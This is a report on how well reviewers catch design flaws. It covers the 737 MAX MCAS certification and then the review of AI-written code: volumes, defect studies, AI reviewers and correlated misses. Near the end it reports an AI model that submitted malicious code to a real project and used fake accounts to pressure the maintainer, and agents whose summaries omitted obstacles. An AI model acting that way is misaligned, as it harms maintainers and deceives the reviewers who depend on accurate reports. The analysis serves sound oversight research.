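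In both crashes, a faulty sensor gave a high angle-of-attack reading when the real angle was normal. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The crew landed safely but did not record using the cut-out switches, so the next crew lacked this information. Indonesian investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a parts supplier, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). But the investigators concluded that MCAS was designed and certified without adequate consideration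 of how likely pilots were to lose control.

### The hazard rating

Boeing had to identify the ways MCAS could fail, rate how serious each would be, and show that the serious ones were rare enough. The aviation website AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing rated unintended activation as "major" in normal flight. That rating, two steps below "catastrophic", meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously.

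For less usual flight conditions, the rating was "hazardous", with a maximum probability of 10⁻⁷, or one in 10 million. Boeing's assessment reached this figure by assuming that the aircraft would be in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time. The system itself then needed a failure probability of only one in 10,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-thousandth figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation. Multiplying by it also helps only if the failure is less dangerous the rest of the time. In both accidents, the false reading triggered MCAS in normal flight, during the climb after take-off, where Boeing had given the failure its milder rating.

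### One sensor

MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, alternating between the left and right sensors from one flight to the next. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors failing or needing to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

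Boeing engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version of it was already flying on an Air Force refuelling tanker. Comparing the two versions would have shown that the one on the 737 MAX lacked several of the tanker's safeguards. Boeing added similar safeguards after the crashes, as its statement on the Indonesian report describes.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX as certified | 737 MAX after the redesign |
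|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Response to a continuing high reading | Moves the stabilizer once | Moves it repeatedly | Moves it once |
| Pilot pulls back on the control column | MCAS switches off | Not enough to stop MCAS | Can override MCAS |

Boeing analysed combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not show that a single false reading had become much more dangerous.

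The sensors also received little attention because the MAX was a modified aircraft. Under the FAA's rules, reviewers examined the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. MCAS was a change, but it relied on the sensors without affecting them. Similarly, a programmer who reviews only changed lines can miss a problem in an old line that the new code relies on.

### A change after the assessment

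Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight turns that airline pilots rarely make, and this version could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The new version could tilt the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

Revision C of the software's requirements covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the analysis needed no update.

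Flight testing revealed a real problem, but Boeing's solution introduced a worse one, and nobody repeated the earlier analysis. Fagan's rule for software addresses this danger by requiring a team to inspect everything again if repairs change more than 5% of it. But a percentage would be a poor criterion here, since changing a few numbers in a table transformed what MCAS could do.

### Four seconds

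Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unintended activation of MCAS within one second and respond correctly three seconds later. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then, which pilots should have been able to handle.

This assumption became much more important when the limit on the stabilizer's movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At that speed, the stabilizer would have reached the original limit in about two seconds, before the pilots were expected to react. Under the new limit, it could keep moving for more than nine seconds. Boeing also assumed that the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position after each activation, and concluded that several activations were no worse than one.

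The figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figures. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots had taken considerably longer to react, even to events they expected.

A failed angle-of-attack sensor also set off other warnings, including false stall warnings and alerts that the pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the NTSB's finding that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS and these warnings together. The crews of the two accident flights and of the Lion Air flight the day before the first crash all reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed.

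### What the reviewers knew

Boeing's engineers had noticed most of the problems. In a simulator test in 2012, one pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer and found the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned this in six versions of an internal document on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. In June 2016, a test pilot reported that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. One engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer thought a pilot might gradually end up with a badly misplaced stabilizer but did not regard this as a safety issue. At a meeting that month, participants decided that no redesign was necessary.

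Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

Some Boeing employees also worked as reviewers for the FAA. The law allows the agency to delegate much of certification to qualified people at the manufacturer, who are supposed to put the FAA's interests first. In December 2015, one of these reviewers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The same person later raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly, but those concerns did not reach the FAA. At least four such employees had worked on or received the documents that mentioned the 10-second test. Boeing found no record that anyone had sent these documents to the FAA, and no rule specifically required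 anyone to do so.

The FAA's own engineers saw only part of the information about MCAS, which was scattered over several documents, many of them revised versions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, without its detailed assumptions, and received it too late to influence the design. The agency originally kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, two months before certification.

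### Missing information, a shared assumption, and pressure

These facts support three explanations for the failure of the review. One is that the FAA lacked information, and the evidence for this is strong. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the change.

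Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, sometimes calling it new, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because FAA staff could have known that the system existed without knowing what would happen if its sensor failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA engineers had been fully informed, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of MCAS and discovered how dangerous it could be. This is a judgement about what people would have done, but it comes from specialists who do such reviews themselves.

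Even with more information, the FAA might have missed the error, because it shared Boeing's wrong assumption. Boeing took its four-second figure from FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer who checked the calculation against that guidance would have found it correct. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violations of the regulations. The best evidence against the assumption was the 10-second test, which the FAA did not have.

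There is also good evidence that the reviewers were under pressure and had weak independence, but it is harder to connect this to particular decisions. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the organisation that reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them covered all of Boeing's airliners with 45 staff, including 24 engineers. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on these Boeing employees, and company procedures discouraged them from taking problems directly to the FAA. Boeing also wanted to spare pilots of the previous model any simulator training, which gave it a commercial reason to play down differences between the two models.

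The panel accepted delegation, which most aviation authorities use, provided the regulator understands the design well enough to supervise the work. The engineers who dismissed the concerns about MCAS gave technical reasons, such as that other warnings would alert the crew, and may well have believed those reasons. A more independent reviewer would have been freer to disagree, but would still have needed a reason to doubt the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

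### An error in the specification

The detailed requirements called for MCAS to use one sensor and to push the nose down again if the reading stayed high, and the software did this. A more careful reading of the code, or even a mathematical proof, would have confirmed that the software met these requirements without revealing the flaw.

The design did conflict with two of Boeing's more general requirements, that MCAS not interfere objectionably with the pilots' control of the aircraft or with recovery from a dive. To check the design against these requirements, reviewers would have had to trace the effects of a false sensor reading through the whole aircraft, including the extra cockpit warnings, and then observe how ordinary pilots coped, which they could not do by reading line by line. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had designed tests of how people would interact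 with MCAS, because nobody had marked it as needing them.

In other kinds of review, people also need to examine the specification separately, preferably including some who did not help write it. They should ask what happens when each input is wrong and what evidence supports each assumption about the users. In the boiler example, they would ask about the broken pressure sensor before anyone compares the program with its requirements.

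### Reforms

Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA set up an independent board to evaluate the redesign of the aircraft's automatic flight controls (*737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). In November 2020, the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again, with the new version of MCAS and simulator training for pilots.

In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law that addresses several of the failures. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a safety assessment. The FAA updated its general rules for safety assessments in 2024, although an advisory group had recommended changes as early as 2001.

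There is less evidence about whether review has improved. In 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised the work its employees do for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere but left some scope for retaliation, for example through decisions on pay. In 2023, the FAA warned of another design flaw in the MAX, which had remained through both the original certification and the 20-month grounding. The system that keeps ice off the engines could overheat the engine housing in dry air. As a temporary measure, the FAA told pilots to switch the system off within five minutes, so safety again depended on the crew acting in time.

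These cases are not enough to calculate how often reviewers catch design errors, because authorities certify few new airliners and nobody plants known errors in the designs to test the reviewers. If the new MCAS never causes an accident, that will be evidence that the redesign is safe, but only weak evidence of how well the FAA would review the next unfamiliar system.

### What the low accident rate owes to review

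Certified airliners are nevertheless very safe. In 2019, the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year average at one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. At that rate, two crashes would take at least 5 million flights on average. The MAX had two within 22 months of entering service, with fewer than 400 aircraft. Each aircraft would have had to fly about 20 times a day from the start for the fleet to make 5 million flights in that time.

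The chair credited certification with a major role in the safety record, but nobody has measured how much of that record comes from examining designs. Testing also contributes. For example, pilots discovered the MAX's poor handling near a stall during testing. Changing designs gradually helps too, because manufacturers can keep parts that have worked for decades. But with the MAX, familiarity made people less likely to re-examine an old sensor that had a new and more dangerous role.

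Learning from accidents probably accounts for a large part of the safety record too. Investigators establish the causes of crashes, and authorities order repairs and amend their regulations. But this protection starts only after people have died, and it may not work the first time. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer, but the order did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later.

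Pilots also prevent some design errors from becoming accidents, so the accident rate understates how many errors reviewers miss. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots safely landed the same plane with the same faulty sensor and flawed software, and a count of fatal crashes leaves that flight out.

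## Reviewing software written by AI

Reviewers of a program written by an AI system may have no designer to question, whereas Boeing's reviewers could question the engineers who had designed MCAS. A programmer describes a task to a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. The agent writes the code, tries it out and corrects some of its own mistakes. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the main program. People who review the change usually do so before someone merges it into the program.

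### How much code AI writes, and how much of it people read

AI companies report the highest shares of AI-written code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers had to approve this code, but the figure does not show how closely they read it. Nolan (2026), in *engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that one engineer, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, had written no code in more than two months.

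Outsiders can check these claims only in part. Anthropic's chief executive said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the average was nearer 50%. The independent evaluator METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

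Shares elsewhere are lower and harder to compare. In a survey by the software company Sonar, cited by EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) put one agent, Claude Code, at about 4% of the changes recorded on the code-sharing website GitHub. Amplifying (2026) found signs of an agent in 21% of 600 recent public pull requests. That is probably a minimum, because people also paste in AI-written code without leaving a sign.

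The companies give less information about how much of the code people read. Anthropic says that engineers direct and review Claude's work and that an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change, but it gives no figure for human reading. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' pull requests merged in public projects had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. In Amplifying's smaller sample of 268 merged pull requests, only 45.5% had a human reviewer.

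Part of the disagreement may come from how reviewers are defined. The developer who assigned the agent its task was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues could report that agents' code got more independent review than human code, or less, depending on whether they counted this developer as an independent reviewer. The developer is only partly independent, since they did not write the code but did choose the task, want it finished, and may have described it wrongly.

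### More code for the same readers

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa (2026) adds that writing code is only part of a researcher's job. But reviewers still have more lines to read, even if many of them are worth little.

Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800. At Fagan's rates for preparation and meeting, one reader would have needed about an hour and a half for each day's code and would now need nearly 12 hours. At Smart Bear's faster limit, the 800 lines would take about two hours, which is still longer than Smart Bear advises reviewing without a break.

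A November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe suggests that many programmers feel this pressure. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that people cannot keep up.

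### Defects in AI-written and human-written code

In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared human and AI versions of 507,044 Python and Java functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of a program. People had published the human versions on GitHub, and three language models each wrote a version from the function's written description. The researchers checked all the versions with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The table gives the share of functions in which the tools flagged at least one problem.

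| Author | Python: defect | Python: vulnerability | Java: defect | Java: vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 5.6% | 34% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 39% | 8.0% | 35% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 8.0% | 70% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 5.7% | 27% | 6.1% |

For ordinary defects, the ranking depends on the language and the model. Qwen ranked worst in Python and best in Java. The security results are more consistent. In both languages, all three models produced more functions with a flagged vulnerability than people did, although Qwen's margin in Python was tiny. In Java, the models' rates were 2 to 6.5 times the human rate.

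Many of the flagged defects would never make a program fail. Almost half of those in the human-written Python code involved using parts of an object that convention marks as internal, which programmers often do deliberately. The models frequently wrote functions that accepted an input and never used it, and their Java code often contained leftover instructions for printing messages to the screen. The researchers did not run any of the functions, so a tidy function that calculated the wrong answer would have counted as free of defects. The human-written functions also came from popular projects, where colleagues or users may already have found some of the mistakes.

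The models in the study are old. The ChatGPT version was GPT-3.5-turbo from April 2023, and the other two were fairly small models that anyone could download. The study included no Claude or Gemini model and no later OpenAI model. It also asked the models for one function at a time, whereas today's agents can read the surrounding program and run the code they write. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to AI-written code from 2026, and even the finding about security needs to be retested.

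More recently, though less systematically, many of Anthropic's staff have judged that Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing corrections 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model decided which attempts succeeded, and it could have missed the same defects as the model that did the work.

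Even if AI-written code had no more defects per line than human-written code, reviewers would miss more defects if they had more code to review and found the same share. Suppose a company's code used to contain 100 defects each month, and reviewers found 60 and missed 40. With eight times as much code of the same quality, there would be 800 defects, and reviewers would miss 320 at the same detection rate. To still miss only 40, they would have to find 95% of the defects. The detection rates that Wagner collected for human-written code are seldom close to 95%.

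### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

People may also review differently once they are used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects during 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with the later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. When the reviews were ordered by experience, the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth.

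In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose while approval of human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody. The agents' changes had not become smaller either.

Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut back their comments most. Yu and colleagues think that these reviewers inspected less after a run of good experiences, but better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. The companies behind the agents released improvements during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. To tell the two explanations apart, they would have needed to know how many defects the reviewers approved early on and how many later. Their suggestion that teams rotate reviewers is still reasonable, because it is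 easy enough to follow.

The data on review time are also ambiguous. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, but most of that delay was probably waiting, so it is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading.

Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer agent-written changes now go unreviewed, which they describe as running in the opposite direction. Both findings can be true, because a project could require someone to review every change while the reviewers become less careful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code. They might have been more suspicious of the AI-generated code, or it might have needed more correction.

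None of these field studies planted defects, so they don't give a detection rate for people reviewing AI-written code. Braz and colleagues tested reviewers on two kinds of flaw, and a similar experiment could put the same flaw in a program written by a person and in one written by a current AI agent. Until researchers run that experiment, detection rates for human code are the nearest substitute.

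### AI as a reviewer's aid

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each bug as a reviewer would, and the critic learned from these examples. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and made fewer false reports, so their contribution was mainly to filter out false alarms.

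Current models are far more capable, and companies use them routinely. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of these bugs had escaped whatever review and testing the company did at the time, so the result measures what the AI adds to people's work. About two thirds of the bugs would still have escaped. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and engineers might have stopped paying attention if they had to read a hundred for every real bug.

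Small experiments with planted defects have produced very different detection rates. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran four AI review set-ups three times each on eight cases. The weakest found the planted defect in 9 of 24 attempts and the strongest in 22. False alarms were rare. One set-up made no mistaken claims among 178, and another made one among 94. However, the three attempts at each case were not independent, because a defect that is easy to find once will probably be easy to find again. After Kwon corrected for this, even the difference between 14 and 22 successes was no longer statistically significant.

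The type of defect explains some of the variation. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions and had AI systems review them. When recognising the bug required knowledge of the field the program was written for, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a value between two known ones (interpolation). In all five of its reviews of this function, Claude warned instead about whether the data were in order, and declared the function correct. The range stayed the same when models from other companies were added.

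No reader could have known from the code alone which interpolation method the client wanted. A written specification would have stated it, so some of the misses reflect a lack of information rather than skill. A human reviewer without the specification would have lacked the same information, unless they knew the field.

An AI reviewer can also identify a defect and still approve the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on repairs that looked plausible but were wrong. At a high-effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong repairs, although its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have treated the behaviour that those repairs got wrong as something the task did not require. A team that merges whatever the AI approves would miss these 16 warnings, but a person who read the comments might act on them.

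Developers often don't act on comments from AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Developers may have thought some of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt were correct but not worth the effort, so the adoption rate doesn't measure how many were wrong. The AI suggestions they did adopt increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did, so later reviewers had more to read.

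### When the author and the reviewer are both AI

An AI reviewer's approval adds little assurance if the reviewer tends to overlook the mistakes that an AI author makes. Suppose a coding agent leaves 20 defects in its code, and an AI reviewer detects 70% of the defects in human code. At that rate, it would find 14 of the 20. But if 10 of them come from a misunderstanding that the two models share, and the reviewer misses all 10, it would find only 7, or 70% of the rest. A second reviewer based on the same model would probably miss the same 10.

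*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises this possibility but could not test it, because the public records did not identify the models or list the code's actual defects. It proposes an experiment in which the same model, a related model and an independent one all review code with known defects.

Evidence from another field suggests that AI reviewers resemble one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms that people and three AI models had made of 82 research papers. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Poor reviewing does not explain the overlap, since GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter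 of the AI criticisms concerned problems that no human reviewer had raised.

This result comes from reviews of research papers rather than software, and overlap in what reviewers find is only indirect evidence about what they miss. Still, it favours pairing an AI reviewer with a person over adding a second AI reviewer. It also weakens Drexler's hope that diverse AI systems could supply many independent critics, at least for systems as similar as these three, which came from different companies.

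It is not yet clear whether a person with AI help now reviews software better than either does alone. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, people working with the AI reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the AI alone, but did not find more real ones. Kim and colleagues scored people and AI systems separately, and the 2026 experiments with planted bugs tested only AI reviewers.

### Flaws that remained for decades

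AI tools have recently given a rough idea of how many flaws human reviewers missed in older software. In its announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described two flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. *When AI builds itself* reports that the model found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks of use.

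These discoveries are good evidence that a serious flaw can go unnoticed in public code even after people have been reading it for many years. They can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws there are in total or how often anyone had read the faulty lines closely. Programmers may have looked at those lines mainly when changing something nearby. Like the later reviewers of the Minneapolis bridge, those who assumed that others had checked such old code had a reason not to check it themselves.

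The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them. Earlier models or patient specialists might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. That would make the discoveries less impressive as an achievement of one model, but they would still show that past reviewers missed flaws people could have found.

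Finding more vulnerabilities makes software safer only once someone fixes them. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them. Each fix is another change to review, and maintainers also have to decide which reports are worth their time.

### Malicious code sent to a real project

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

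The absence of harm is weak evidence about how well the maintainer reviewed the change. A maintainer can reject a malicious change because they spotted the malicious part, but also because they distrust a stranger or lack time. Only the first reason counts as detection. A single attempt also can't establish a detection rate.

The fake accounts are more informative because they had nothing to do with how well the code was disguised. Maintainers of public projects often work alone and have to judge how much attention a change deserves. If several people seem to want it, the maintainer may assume that some of them have read it. Jia Tan exploited a similar weakness in XZ Utils, getting the backdoor in by winning the maintainer's trust. An AI system can easily write messages from many invented users, so support from unknown accounts should no longer count as evidence that anyone has checked the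 code.

### What carries over from human-written code

Much of the earlier evidence concerns how people read code, which probably doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote it. Reviewers will still have trouble with defects spread over several files and with flaws that match no familiar pattern. They should find more vulnerabilities when asked to look for security problems. Comparing code with its specification will not reveal a mistake in the specification.

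The old detection rates may not apply to software written by AI, because reviewers will meet a different mix of defects under different conditions. To collect programmers' ideas about these differences, Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 blog articles and online discussions. They had a language model label the relevant passages in a sample of 3,100, then built a set of hypotheses from the results by hand. The sample shows what programmers believe, and it includes advertising and possibly text written by AI. Three of the hypotheses directly concern whether the old detection rates still apply.

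Reviewers have often treated clumsy code as a hint that the author was careless, and paid it more attention. AI systems write clean, conventional code whether or not it is correct, so reviewers lose that hint. Several programmers in the sample said that polish made reviewers approve code faster. Underhanded code contests show that tidy programs can deceive experts, but the entrants were trying to deceive. Some programmers instead say they distrust AI code and read every line. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by giving reviewers the same defect in neat and untidy versions of a program.

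The volume of code is the most likely reason for detection rates to fall. The developers at Bosch, who found most of the defects, had no time limit and only a few hundred lines to read. A reviewer with 20 pull requests waiting will probably skim, and many programmers in the sample admit to skimming or complain about it. They also worry that people who rarely write code or read it closely will gradually lose the skill to review it.

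The third difference is that AI-written code has no human author to question. Programmers say that it takes longer to review because they have to work out what it was meant to do, and nobody on the team remembers deciding that. A reviewer can ask the agent, but its answer is newly generated text and may not match how the code came about. The Pvote reviewers trusted the software's human author too much even after he had warned them, and reviewers could also trust an agent too much if it explains the code fluently.

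Agents also write summaries of their work, which busy reviewers use to decide where to look. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. If a missing file held a boiler's pressure limits and the agent guessed them without saying so, the code could look complete and everything in the summary could be true. A reviewer would discover the guess only by checking where the limits came from.

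## From detection rates to a limit on harm

When reviewers find no serious flaw in a new program, the chance that it still contains one depends on their detection rate and on how common such flaws were before review.

### What to believe after a clean review

Suppose 1% of programs have a serious flaw before review, and reviewers notice half of these flaws. Of 100,000 programs, 1,000 are flawed. The reviewers stop 500 of them and let the other 500 through, along with 99,000 sound programs. About 0.5% of the programs that pass (500 of 99,500) therefore contain a serious flaw.

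If π is the probability that a program had a serious flaw before the review and *d* is the detection rate, the probability that it has one after a clean review is

π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*)

The numerator is the chance that the program has a flaw and the reviewers miss it, and the denominator is the chance that they find nothing. The formula assumes at most one serious flaw per program and no false alarms.

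| Chance of a serious flaw before review | After a clean review, *d* = 50% | *d* = 80% | *d* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

Halving a 1% risk of a serious flaw may be well worth the money for a single program. But a company that releases 1,000 programs, each with the remaining 0.5% risk, should expect about five to have a serious flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

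The probability of a flaw before review is often harder to estimate than the detection rate. For ordinary programs, a company can count the flaws in its past releases, though this count misses undiscovered flaws. A new AI system that might deceive its users has no such record. Someone who believes that it sabotages half of its programs should still put the risk that a program is sabotaged at about 17% after reviewers who catch 80% of flaws find nothing.

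### Adding reviewers

In the second experiment by Braz and colleagues, 54% of the reviewers with a tailored checklist missed the password in the log. The probability that five such reviewers, working separately, would all miss it is 0.54⁵, or about 5%. This calculation is sound for that one flaw, but it would be too optimistic if the miss rate were an average over easy and hard flaws, as with the structural errors in the earlier example.

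The best-known test of independence involved people who wrote programs rather than reviewed them. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority decides the output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

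Six versions never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, yet four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

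The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that other applications might give different results. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that later experiments confirmed their main finding. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce, and people have started experimenting with them (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Versions from a single AI model could easily share more mistakes than versions from 27 students.

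Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same model to the search for flaws. Let *m* be the probability that a typical reviewer misses a particular flaw. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability *m*². Averaged over all flaws, this comes to

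average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

Multiplying the average miss rates leaves out the variance in how hard flaws are to find. Unless every flaw is equally hard to find, this makes repeated reviews of the same kind look better than they are. A flaw that one reviewer has missed is probably a hard one, so the next reviewer is more likely than usual to miss it too.

When the second reviewer uses a different method, the covariance between the two methods' miss rates replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same flaws are hard for both methods. It is negative if the flaws that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair then misses fewer flaws than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

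Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs. The programs contained 16 seeded faults taken from real projects. The results that counted came from 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it. The table gives the average share of faults a team would miss. The last two rows extend the calculation to teams of five.

| Team | Faults missed | Prediction if misses were independent |
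|---|---|---|
| One reader | 42.6% | |
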